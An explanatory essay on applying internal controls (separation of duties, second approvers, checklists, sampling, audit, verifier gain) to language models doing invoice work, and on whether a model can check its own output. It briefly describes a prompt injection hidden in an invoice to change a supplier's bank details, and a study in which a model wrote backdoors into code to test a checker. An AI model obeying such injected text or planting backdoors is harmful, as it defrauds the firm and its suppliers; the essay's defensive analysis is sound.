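# Controls for unreliable workers, and whether a language model can check itself

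## What controls are and why language models need them

Internal controls are the rules, checks and divisions of work that an organisation uses to limit the harm from its own mistakes. Suppose a clerk enters 1,000 supplier invoices a week into a firm's accounts. Some entries will be wrong. The clerk might swap two digits, enter a bill twice, or record a freight charge under office supplies. The firm relies on controls rather than looking for a perfect clerk. Its entry form rejects impossible dates, a second person approves payments, someone compares the month's entries with the suppliers' statements, and the firm asks for its money back when it has overpaid.

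Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, now do this kind of clerical work too, and they also get some of it wrong. Many people who build with them propose the firm's old solution of putting controls around an unreliable worker instead of waiting for a reliable one. The most readily available checker is the model itself. Whether it can serve as the control on its own work depends on how independent its mistakes in checking are from its mistakes in the work.

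A control is any rule, separation of duties, supervision or check that prevents, finds or corrects a worker's errors. The worker is the person or model that does the task, and the checker is the person, model or program that judges the result. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, sorts controls by timing in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which federal agencies must follow. A preventive control stops an error before it takes effect, such as a form that rejects 31 February as a date. A detective control finds the error afterwards, and its value depends on how quickly someone then corrects it. The correction can fix the single error (recover the overpayment) or the process that let it through (redesign the form). GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, because it usually costs less. It says controls provide only "reasonable,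 not absolute, assurance", because people make mistakes, managers override the rules and employees sometimes collude.

GAO also observes that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. This is true of a program that adds up the lines of an invoice and compares the sum with the total, because it does so the same way every time. A language model is also software, but it works differently.

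A language model continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers (the weights) until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. They then train it further towards answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Given an invoice and an instruction, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The same invoice can therefore produce different entries on two runs, and Stack Overflow's *Reliability for unreliable LLMs* (2025) treats this variation as fundamental to these systems. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools and runs in a loop. The model outputs a request, such as to look up a purchase order or post a payment, and the software carries it out. The software then adds the result to the text the model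 uses for the next step, so a mistake in an early step becomes part of the input to later ones.

Nothing in this procedure marks a wrong answer as wrong, so an incorrect supplier number looks just like a correct one. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from the committee of accounting bodies whose framework GAO adapts for government, warns that such output can be "confidently wrong" and tells firms to treat it as claims that need validation. Its examples of work done with generative AI include matching supplier invoices to purchase orders. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compares a language model with human abstractors at extracting data from ultrasound reports, a task much like invoice entry, and notes that the model's mistakes of meaning still fitted the required format. In the same way, a format check that rejects an impossible date will accept a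 real cost centre entered for the wrong purchase. A human reader may not do much better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), an interpretive study of exchanges between people and models, concludes that fluent prose and tidy citations can hide factual errors.

### Managing models as one manages people

The proposal to treat language models as unreliable staff comes mostly from practitioners. *Managing (dialogues with) unreliable things*, a blog post about conversational software, describes the models as components almost as erratic as people. It says that "common-sense methods of dealing with unreliable people apply", but adds that automation was supposed to remove the need for them.

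*Bureaucracy is all you need*, an online manifesto, argues that society gets reliable systems out of unreliable components through bureaucracy, meaning defined responsibilities, required reports and people who check one another. It proposes that agents work the same way. In its example, an agent called Dave finds medical research articles and another called Pat summarises them. Each is right 90% of the time, and the manifesto claims that by checking with each other they bring the whole system above 90%, "since they're likely not wrong at the same time".

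The whole argument depends on that clause. Suppose two such agents each get 100 of the firm's 1,000 invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10. If they err on the same invoices, both will be wrong on all 100, and the second agent adds nothing. The essay gives no reason to expect independent errors. A reader also commented that someone who is right 80% of the time can only make flawless work worse by checking it. That is true whenever the checker's verdict is final, so a check is justified only if it improves the work overall.

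Others make weaker claims. The programmer Simon Willison writes that quite a lot of management experience transfers to "managing" coding agents, such as communicating clearly and setting achievable goals. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, titled an essay on agents *Management as AI superpower*. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) review an account of how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a research tool out of several agents. They think Anthropic's account reads like a classical manual on delegation, which tells managers to state the objective, specify the output, say which tools to use, and set boundaries.

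Advice of this kind is about getting good work out of agents. It can be sound without explaining how to catch bad work. The same two writers had been much more doubtful about that subject a year earlier.

### Where the comparison fails, and where the model is easier

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) starts from the idea that the controls people have developed over centuries fit the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because anyone who does one task for too long starts to make mistakes. Hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient.

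Human mistakes also come with warning signs. People make more of them at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired or distracted. One wrong answer suggests others on related topics, and people who are out of their depth will often admit it. The invoice firm relies on all of these signs. A supervisor rereads the entries from late on Friday, checks the clerk's first foreign-currency bills, and trusts the clerk to ask when an invoice makes no sense. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's mistakes lack these signs. The model makes errors at seemingly random times, the errors don't cluster around particular topics, and it states wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

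Models don't get tired at the end of the week, but Schneier and Sanders's claim that their errors are spread evenly is more doubtful. Their essay argues from examples, and from the models of early 2025. In *Who Fails Where?*, the model's errors clustered in the fields that required interpretation, while the human abstractors had trouble with other types of field. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that on a set of reasoning puzzles, the mix of error types in language models looks rather human. Schneier and Sanders themselves list similarities between models and people. For example, a small change of wording can change a model's answer, just as it can change a person's answer to a survey question.

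Even when a person and a model make the same type of error, the firm still needs to know whether they make it on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which deals with doctors and models, gives the example of anchoring, in which a doctor fixates on a first impression and a model's answer depends on the content and order of its prompt. These two failures may not happen with the same patients. The paper also raises the possibility that a model trained on medical text by human authors has absorbed the rules of thumb that mislead doctors. So a firm that replaces its clerk with a model cannot assume that errors will occur in the same places as before, or that a human reviewer will be strong where the model is weak. It has to compare the person and the model on the same invoices.

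A second clerk brings different schooling and different bad habits, but a second copy of a model has the same weights as the first. If those weights lead the model to misread one supplier's layout, every copy will tend to misread it on every invoice from that supplier. COSO warns that automation scales errors along with efficiency. Copies can also defeat a separation of duties without colluding, as two employees would have to, because each can arrive at the same wrong figure on its own. Using a different model only partly helps, because different models also make some of the same mistakes, especially when they come from one developer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore advises firms to find out which of their agents share a base model, especially where a model does the verifying.

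GAO counts supervision, performance evaluation and rewards among the ways to control a workforce, and all of them depend on a worker who cares about the outcome. The newsletter essay *Holding AI Accountable* says that when you pay someone for good work, "what you're actually buying is their incentive to not do bad work". A clerk who keeps paying the wrong supplier may be fired, but a model has no job or reputation to lose. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) makes the same point using principal-agent theory, which studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. Principals usually make up for what they cannot see by monitoring and by reward or punishment. To use reward or punishment on an AI agent, they would have to know what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do. Developers do apply numerical rewards during training, and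 early users of ChatGPT thought it did better when they offered it a tip, but neither gives a firm the kind of hold it has over an employee. The firm can still monitor the model, and its own people still have incentives to do so, because the law can hold a principal liable for negligent supervision.

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) want to borrow from the study of organisations, but they argue that a system of agents cannot simply adopt the structure of the human organisation it imitates. One of their reasons is that agents keep to their assigned roles only imperfectly over a long exchange, and separating duties does little good if the approver drifts into doing the clerk's job.

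In other respects, the model is much easier to control than a clerk. Before giving it live invoices, the firm can test it on last year's, whose correct entries are already known, and can repeat the whole test whenever the vendor changes the model. The firm can also ask the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. Schneier and Sanders recommend this because machines can be questioned repeatedly in a way that people would not tolerate.

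How much repetition helps depends on the cause of the error. If the model produced a wrong amount because it picks fragments partly by chance, most other runs will give a different amount and expose the error. If the model regularly mistakes the total with tax for the total without tax on one supplier's layout, the firm will pay for twenty runs that all give the same wrong figure, and will be more confident in that figure as a result.

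### What "its own control" could mean

*Managing (dialogues with) unreliable things* explains that a language model is stateless, which means it carries nothing over from one reply to the next. A conversation appears to continue because software feeds the earlier exchange back in as text. So while a clerk checking their own work cannot forget having entered an invoice, whoever sets up a model's self-check decides how much of the past the model sees.

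In a same-conversation check, the model enters the invoice and is then asked to check its entry. Its input now contains the invoice, its own answer and any reasoning it wrote along the way. The model therefore has the full context, perhaps including an earlier note that this supplier bills in dollars, but it also has an argument for the answer it is judging. A second reading may well catch a careless slip, but it seems less likely to catch a misreading that the earlier text defends at length.

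A fresh-copy check gives the invoice and the entry to the same model in a new conversation, without the history. The earlier argument is gone, and with it any pull that it exerted. The weights are still the same, so the new copy remains prone to whatever the model gets wrong as a matter of habit. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design for organisations made up largely of agents, is frank about this among its own limitations: "Separation does not guarantee independence." Independence here means that the checker is no more likely to err on the items where the worker erred than on any others. The fresh copy can also go wrong in a way that the original would not. If the note about dollars stayed behind in the old conversation, the copy may reject an entry that was right. (A cross-model check, in which a different model judges the output, changes the weights as well, and is no longer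 self-control in the strict sense.)

The model can also check its work against outside evidence, meaning information that comes from neither the worker's nor the checker's judgment, such as a purchase order, a delivery note, or a sum that an ordinary program has computed from the invoice lines. Suppose a fraudster sends a bill in the name of a regular supplier, but with a new bank account number. The number in the entry matches the number on the bill, so rereading the bill, in the old conversation or a new one, may not reveal a problem, however capable the model is. Comparing the number with the bank details on file would show that it has changed.

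This check can fail separately from the work because the file existed before either copy ran. But the model still has to fetch the right record, read it correctly and decide whether a mismatch matters, and the record may be out of date. It is also unclear how much of the check's value comes from the model, since the firm would have little need for a second copy if a fixed program could make the same comparison.

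## Choosing a kind of control: what organisations do with error-prone people

A firm can deal with errors by checking finished work, setting rules for how people work, limiting what any one person may do, or hiring people it trusts and largely leaving them alone. Which of these makes sense depends mostly on what the firm can observe.

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, reduces the choice to two questions: whether the organisation knows which steps will give the right result, and whether it can measure that result. The answers give four cases, and he has an example of each.

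| | It understands the steps | It does not fully understand the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **It can measure the result** | Prescribe the steps or inspect the result (the Apollo moon flights) | Inspect the result (a fashion boutique) |
| **It cannot measure the result well** | Prescribe the steps (a tin-can plant) | Select people carefully and rely on shared norms (a research laboratory) |

In the tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow the prescribed steps knows that proper cans are coming out, even without looking at one. Nobody can write down the rules for being a good fashion buyer, but a boutique owner can measure how quickly each buyer's stock sells and how far the shop has to mark down the leftovers. The Apollo programme could have used either method, watching the steps or measuring the results. Ouchi says an organisation with that choice should use the cheaper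 method, and because a single failed flight would have cost so much, hundreds of ground controllers watched every step. A company laboratory can use neither method, because nobody can prescribe the steps to a discovery and its value may take decades to show. The company therefore relies on what Ouchi calls "clan" control. It hires a few people whose long schooling has taught them the values of their profession, and it keeps up the seminars and journal articles that reward those values.

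Invoice entry mostly belongs in the same cell as the moon flights, because the firm can write the steps down and compare the entry with the bill and the purchase order. Some invoices still need judgment, such as one for a software licence that three departments share. Ouchi expects such exceptions, and says an organisation can write a fairly small set of rules for 90% of events and leave the other 10% to a superior. Different parts of surgery belong in different cells. A team knows exactly how to count sponges, but nobody can reduce a whole operation to rules, and the patient's recovery depends on much besides the surgeon. Ouchi therefore places hospitals among the organisations that depend on selection and long socialisation. Research stays in the last cell, although someone can still check its arithmetic.

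Ouchi argues that watching people is expensive. His main case is the parts division of a large company, where 22 people in purchasing bought about 100,000 different items a year, while the warehouse employed about 1,400 people. He attributes the difference to the type of control, because purchasing officers could compare competing bids while foremen had to observe their workers. But most of the warehouse staff were presumably moving boxes, and managers made up about 11% of them, against 14% in purchasing, so the headcounts illustrate his argument but are weak evidence for it. He argues more convincingly that close, obvious monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, and that those who merely comply need still more supervision.

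Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and concluded that watching behaviour and measuring output are not substitutes. An organisation must also either judge people's performance precisely or be able to trust them because they share its goals. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, makes these two conditions the basis for choosing a form of control.

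If a language model enters the invoices, the firm's position in the table changes. The firm still understands how a person should enter an invoice, but nobody can follow the model's computation closely enough to infer that an entry is correct, so the tin-can plant's method of watching the work fails. This gives the firm more reason to inspect results. It also makes the last cell a poor fit for a model, because control there depends on trusting the worker's values.

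COSO's general framework (2013) describes what has to surround any single device, in five components: a control environment (clear responsibilities and standards of conduct), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Most of the devices below are control activities. COSO's February 2026 guidance on generative AI applies the same five components to models. An early recommendation in it is to ask whether the task needs generative AI at all, since simpler automation is sometimes more reliable. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes guidance of this kind from COSO's authoritative frameworks.

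### Separating duties

In the invoice firm, one person adds new suppliers to the list, another approves invoices and a third releases payments. An employee with all three powers could invent a supplier, approve its bill and send the money to their own account. When these powers are divided, an employee can commit the same fraud only with accomplices or with colleagues who don't check.

Separation of duties is less effective against honest mistakes. If the clerk types 1,540 as 1,450 and the approver sees only the entry, the payment will be wrong even though three people have handled it. Someone later in the process can catch the mistake only by checking the entry against something the clerk did not produce, such as the bill or the purchase order.

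Collusion is the best-known way for separation of duties to fail, but there are more ordinary ones. Someone covers for a colleague on holiday and holds two powers for a fortnight. People change jobs and keep their old permissions. A manager with the right to override the system uses it to clear a backlog. A firm with four office staff may have too few people to separate the duties.

COSO extends the principle to the settings of an AI system. Whoever can edit a model's instructions, or the confidence score above which it posts an entry without review, has about as much power over payments as an approver. COSO therefore wants different people to configure the system and to review its output. In its example, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Several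 people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone then samples the new postings. COSO uses the term "threshold creep" for successive changes that gradually lead to too much automation.

### Approval by a second person

A second person can catch any error visible in the material they look at. This check fails when they sign without reading, which is tempting when almost every invoice is fine. The clerk may also take less care because an approver comes next, and the approver may assume that the clerk was careful.

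An approver's signature looks the same whether the approver redid the work or looked only at the AI system's output. COSO distinguishes the two cases for financial reporting. If management approves a posting after looking only at the AI system's own output, the company is relying on the AI. If the person responsible redoes the match, for all items or for a sample, and documents the review, the company is not relying on the AI in that sense. The company may rely on the AI, but it then has to keep evidence about the system, including its instructions, configuration and model version. A firm that counts an approver's signature as an independent check should therefore ask what the approver looked at.

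Hospitals have studied this control more than most organisations, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The benefit seems to be small, and researchers have not measured it well. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The second checker therefore prevented about one error in every 1,160 medicines, a fall of 29%, and the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that this mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of an omitted dose, but from observational data in which only 260 prescriptions had a double check. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one.

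*Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how hard such data are to interpret. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that checked every drug (odds ratio 1.65, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 5.36), although they should have done worst if second checks prevented most errors. The units reported their own errors, and the analysis did not adjust for other differences between them. Some units may have introduced checks for high-alert drugs because they had already had errors, or they may simply have recorded errors more diligently.

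One reason for the weak results is that staff often don't do the second check as the rule describes. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of giving opioids, participants performed a median of one of the double check's seven items. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% performed any of the other items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, lists the obstacles: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, no second nurse available, and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

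The review also distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says "five milligrams, yes?" and the second agrees. Both leave the same two signatures in the record. Most of the comparative studies did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it, so the small average benefit is weak evidence of how well an independent check would work. The second nurse in a primed check is much like a model checking its entry while its earlier answer is still in the conversation.

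### Checklists

Checklists are for people who know what to do but sometimes forget to do it. They cannot help with errors nobody thought to put on the list, and they fail when people tick the boxes without doing the steps.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and at the end the nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and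 the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

These are very large effects for a list, and the design can't show that the list alone caused them. The study had no comparison hospitals, so the result includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same months. The researchers also told each local team where its hospital fell short, helped to train the staff and visited every site. They tracked six of the safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% before the checklist to 56.7% afterwards, so more than four in ten still missed at least one. The death rate roughly halved in the lower-income hospitals, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the high-income ones it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

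Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined the effect of checklists across a whole health system. Ontario had required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one within about two years. The study compared 109,341 procedures before adoption with 106,370 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for the mix of patients and procedures, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the halving in the earlier study. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three.

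Several explanations could all be true. Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, because about 61% of their procedures were day surgery, compared with roughly 10% in the eight-hospital study, and their patients were already much less likely to die. Ontario's figures also came from administrative records, while Haynes and colleagues had a trained data collector at every hospital. And the Ontario teams may not have used the checklist properly, although almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted those reports in an editorial replying to the study, as covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). The reported rates are also from 2013, well after the months that Urbach and colleagues compared, and they record only that someone marked the checklist as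 complete.

Later studies have had mixed results. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* (Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2016) analysed 70,639 surgical encounters at one Chilean hospital and found that the odds of death were almost 30% lower after the hospital introduced the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) reviewed 25 studies and reached the conclusion in its title. One of them, an American study of 6,935 operations, found that wound infections after colorectal surgery fell by half while the overall death rate stayed about the same.

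It seems likely that surgical checklists help when teams carry out the steps, but that requiring teams to report compliance doesn't make them do so. The invoice firm can apply this when designing its own checks. A clerk can tick a box marked "compared with purchase order" without comparing anything. If the clerk has to enter the purchase order number, and the software looks it up, it is harder to complete the form without doing at least part of the work.

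### Supervision, sampling and audit

The foreman in Ouchi's warehouse walks the floor, asks workers why they are doing a job a particular way, moves people between tasks and looks at each worker's output at the end of the day. This supervision catches departures from procedure early and deals with cases no rule covers. It works less well in an office, where a clerk who is misreading an invoice looks just like one who is reading it correctly. It also requires a supervisor who knows the work and has time to watch.

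Sampling inspection checks only some of the work. If 100 of the week's 1,000 entries are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain about five wrong ones, enough to show the firm that it has a problem. The other 95 or so stay in the accounts unless someone looks for them and corrects them. If the week contains a single fraudulent invoice, the same sample has only a 5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often errors happen, but it is unlikely to stop a rare, expensive one. It can also mislead if the sample is not random, for example if the clerk chooses which invoices the inspector sees.

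An audit happens later and covers the controls as well as the entries. The auditor checks who had permission to create suppliers in March, whether the second approver was a different person, and whether anyone followed up the exceptions. This can expose an approval step that stopped working months earlier. But by then the money has gone out, and the auditor depends on records that the department kept. People are also more careful when they expect an audit, which is part of its value.

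Inspecting entries one at a time will not catch some errors, such as a missing entry. COSO gives the example of an accounting team that used generative AI to record expected expenses before the bills arrived, based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model did not adjust and left that supplier's cost out of the monthly accounts. The team noticed the omission when it compared actual figures with expected ones at the end of the month. It then added alerts for changes in a supplier's billing pattern and a regular review by the controller, the manager responsible for the accounts.

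### Deming's objection to inspection

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, pressed an objection for decades that applies to all of these checks. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he told managers to build quality into the product instead of depending on inspection. By the time an inspector rejects a part, the factory has already paid to make it. Rejecting the part also doesn't fix the cause of the defect, so the factory will keep making bad parts and paying people to find them.

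The objection applies to invoices. Suppose one supplier prints the total with tax where every other supplier prints the total without it. The firm can pay a second person to catch the mistakes this causes every week, or it can ask the supplier for an electronic invoice with labelled fields, which would largely eliminate them. Ouchi's tin-can plant is the ideal case of Deming's advice, because a process that is right at every step leaves no mistakes for an inspector to catch.

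The reply is that a firm can only build quality into a process that it understands and can change. Deming partly accepted this. He objected to mass inspection but made an exception for work in which mistakes are inevitable but intolerable, such as paperwork in banks and insurance companies. A firm can also use inspection to find which part of the process to fix. For example, a weekly sample might show that most errors come from three suppliers, and this takes far less checking than mass inspection.

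A firm controls less of the process when the worker is a language model. It usually can't change the weights of a model it rents from a developer, and it can't remove every error by writing better instructions. But it can change the invoices that reach the model, the fields the model has to fill in and the parts of the job it gives to ordinary programs. It makes sense to change these first and then inspect the model's output, because this leaves fewer errors for a checker to miss.

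### Which devices work on a model

Permissions transfer best, because they don't depend on the worker's cooperation. If the model that reads invoices has no tool for changing bank details, it cannot change them, whatever text it produces. This also protects against fraud. A fraudster can hide an instruction in an invoice telling the model to update the supplier's account number (a prompt injection). The model may well try to follow the instruction, but the attempt will fail. The model can still do harm within its permissions, such as by entering the wrong amount.

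This suggests that separation of duties both limits what any one worker can do and brings a second judgment to the same transaction. The limits carry over fully to models, even if every step uses a copy of the same one, because the software enforces them. The benefit of a second judgment carries over only to the extent that the copies' errors are independent.

Narrow tasks also help. A model that only extracts the supplier, date and amount can do less damage than one that runs the whole payment process, and the firm can measure its results field by field. In Ouchi's terms, narrowing the task moves work into the cells of the table where the firm can measure the result. In COSO's invoice example, the model only extracts fields from suppliers' documents, a person reviews new templates and low-confidence fields, and the firm samples accuracy every month.

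Software can also enforce conventions that a human team would have to remember. In *Steerability via constraints*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Winninger (2026) claims that access control, network restrictions and strict coding conventions enforced by tools transfer directly from large engineering teams to agents that write code. Winninger distrusts written instructions because a model may not follow them. A type checker, by contrast, rejects code that gives a function the wrong kind of data, however the agent justifies it.

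Winninger tested part of this claim. He specified 11 backdoors (hidden flaws that an attacker could exploit) and had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write them into a Python program of about 500 lines. All of them got past the automatic tests and rules, so the experiment measured whether strict rules make the remaining flaws easier for a checker to see, not how many flaws the rules block. The checker was Gemma 4 e4b, a small model that examined one function at a time.

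The program came in two versions that behaved identically. One followed ordinary coding habits. In the other, the constrained version, the code stated precisely what kind of data each function accepts and returns, and each module's rules were at the top of that module instead of in a central document. Winninger ran each version with and without a small tool for looking up a summary of any part of the code. With the ordinary version and no tool, the checker caught six of the 11 flaws. It caught nine with either the tool or the constraints alone, and ten with both. The miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, fell from 45% to 9%.

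The constraints increased false alarms. Every warning about the ordinary version pointed to a real flaw, but with the constraints alone, only 88.9% did. Adding the tool raised this to 95.7%. Winninger suspects that the checker warns too often when it has rules to apply but no efficient way to verify them.

The experiment is too small to be strong evidence. The checker caught only four more flaws, and a fair coin lands the same way four times in a row once in every eight attempts. An earlier version of the checker's instructions gave the opposite result, with four of eight flaws caught using both aids and five of eight using neither. Winninger reports this himself, calls the experiment preliminary and concludes that the way of asking matters as much as the constraints. He also acknowledges that the experiment mixes two causes. Three of the four extra catches involved rules that apply across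 the whole program, and in the constrained version the checker had those rules right next to the code. The benefit may come largely from where the rules were placed. That would still be useful to the invoice firm, which could show the checker a supplier's special terms alongside each bill from that supplier. But one model produced the flaws and a different one checked for them, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether a model can check its own work.

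Checklists are less useful for language models than they might seem. Some of the surgical checklist's benefit may come from having people who may never have worked together introduce themselves and voice their concerns. A model has no team to talk to, and it can write "confirmed" beside all 19 items without having looked anything up, much as a hospital can report 100% compliance without doing every check. A checklist does some good if each item leaves evidence that an ordinary program can verify, such as the record the model retrieved.

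Supervision and audit partly transfer to language models. The firm can log everything the model reads and every action it requests without causing the resentment that Ouchi warned of. Somebody has to read the logs, though, and people's attention fades when most of what they review is fine. Checking a sample of entries works for a model as it does for a clerk. But an audit loses its deterrent effect, because the chance of one next quarter does not make a model more careful.

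COSO suggests that generative AI can take over some of this checking, for instance by comparing outputs "across independent models". As with the second nurse, the value of the check depends on whether the second judgment is independent.

Motivation and shared norms transfer worst to language models. A laboratory director can leave a scientist alone for two years because a long apprenticeship has shown what the scientist cares about, and because colleagues will notice bad work. Developers do train models towards certain behaviour, which is a little like professional training, but a firm using the model took no part in that training and cannot tell from it how the model will handle an unusual invoice. The firm can choose a model by testing several on past work, but only if it knows the right answers. For work whose results it cannot judge, it cannot run such a test and would do better to keep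 a person it has reason to trust in charge.

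## Measuring the errors and calculating what a check is worth

Before the invoice firm pays for a check, it needs to know how often its worker is wrong, what the mistakes cost, and which ones the check would catch. It can estimate the error rate by drawing a random sample of entries each week and redoing them from the original bills. Supplier complaints aren't enough to measure errors, because a supplier seldom complains about being paid twice.

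### What to record about each error

For each wrong entry, the firm should record the kind of mistake, what it costs if nobody corrects it, and what information would expose it. The log below covers a week of 1,000 invoices and uses invented figures.

| Kind of error | Entries | Average cost of each | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cost centre | 60 | $5 | Knowing what the purchase was for |
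| Total with tax entered as total without tax | 25 | $60 | Adding up the invoice lines |
| Misread amount | 10 | $70 | A second reading of the bill |
| Bill entered twice | 5 | $300 | A search of earlier entries |

The worker got 900 of the 1,000 entries right, so its accuracy is 90%. But that figure counts a wrong cost centre and a double payment equally, although one costs $5 and the other $300. Suppose the firm switches to a model that makes half as many cost-centre errors and twice as many double payments. Accuracy rises to 92.5%, but the weekly cost of errors also rises, from $4,000 to $5,350.

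The last column matters when the firm chooses a control, because rereading a bill won't expose a double entry.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes programming faults in much this way. The programs in the study read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. For several faults, the paper reports what the programmer got wrong, how many of a million random test cases failed as a result, and that the fault had survived an earlier acceptance test of 200 cases. In one program, the programmer had typed an *i* where a *j* belonged. This mistake caused only 1,297 of the million cases to fail, so a run of 200 tests has about a 77% chance of missing it, even though it looks easy to catch.

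Knight and Leveson counted failures without measuring their severity. Each program produced 241 results per test case, but only the launch decision was a real output, and the rest were intermediate steps. They recorded a failure if any of the 241 was wrong. This suited their purpose, but an air force could not use the count to work out how often the interceptor would launch by mistake.

A log built from weekly samples is also a poor guide to rare errors such as fraud, so the firm has to estimate those risks some other way.

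### Miss rate, false alarm rate and verifier gain

A check that accepts or rejects each entry can accept a wrong one or reject a right one. Each mistake has its own rate:

- **miss rate** = wrong entries accepted ÷ all wrong entries
- **false alarm rate** = right entries rejected ÷ all right entries

The firm can estimate these only from entries whose correct values it already knows. To combine them into a measure of what the check achieves, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, defined a quantity they call verifier gain:

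- **verifier gain** = share of accepted entries that are right − share of all entries that were right before checking

Their paper tests how well language models check one another's answers. It counts an answer that the checker accepts as a "positive", so its "false positive rate" is the miss rate and its "false negative rate" is the false alarm rate. Papers that count a reported error as a "positive" use the two terms the other way round.

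Suppose the firm is choosing between two checks. Both reject 45 of the 900 right entries, a false alarm rate of 5%. The weak check accepts 70 of the 100 wrong entries and the strong one accepts 20. These rates are invented too.

| | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 70% | 20% |
| Right entries accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong entries accepted | 70 | 20 |
| Share of accepted entries that are right | 855 of 925 (92.4%) | 855 of 875 (97.7%) |
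| Verifier gain | 2.4 points | 7.7 points |
| Entries rejected | 75 | 125 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 88.5% | 93.5% |

The last row shows the accuracy of the check itself, which is misleading. A check that accepted everything would be right on 900 of the 1,000 entries, giving it 90% accuracy, higher than the weak check's, but it would catch no errors. Lu and colleagues point out that accuracy is an incomplete guide to a checker's usefulness. In their tests, larger models were more accurate as checkers and raised fewer false alarms, but their miss rates were less consistent and often went up. A firm that upgraded its checker based on accuracy alone could end up with more wrong entries in its accounts.

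One formula covers every case. Let *a* be the share of entries that are right before checking, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Then

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f* − *m*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*m*]

The part in square brackets is the share of entries the check accepts. For the strong check, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.75 ÷ 0.875, or 0.077.

The check helps only if (1 − *f* − *m*) is positive, which means it is more likely to accept a right entry than a wrong one. At zero, the check is no better than rejecting entries at random, and below zero the accepted entries contain a larger share of errors than the original pile.

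Because of the factor (1 − *a*), a check gains less when the worker is better. If the worker made only 10 errors in 1,000 instead of 100, the same strong check would catch eight of them and wrongly reject about 50 correct entries. The gain would fall from 7.7 points to 0.8.

Verifier gain describes only the accepted entries, so somebody still has to deal with the rejected ones. Lu and colleagues had the worker model try again until the checker accepted an answer, up to ten times. Across 144 pairings of worker and checker, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three. They treat the gain as an upper limit on what retries can achieve.

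Retries might not reach that limit for invoices, because they don't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. A checker whose verdict varies from run to run will probably accept the wrong entry eventually. So the firm should allow at most two retries, then pass the entry to a person or to a program that has other information.

### Putting a price on it

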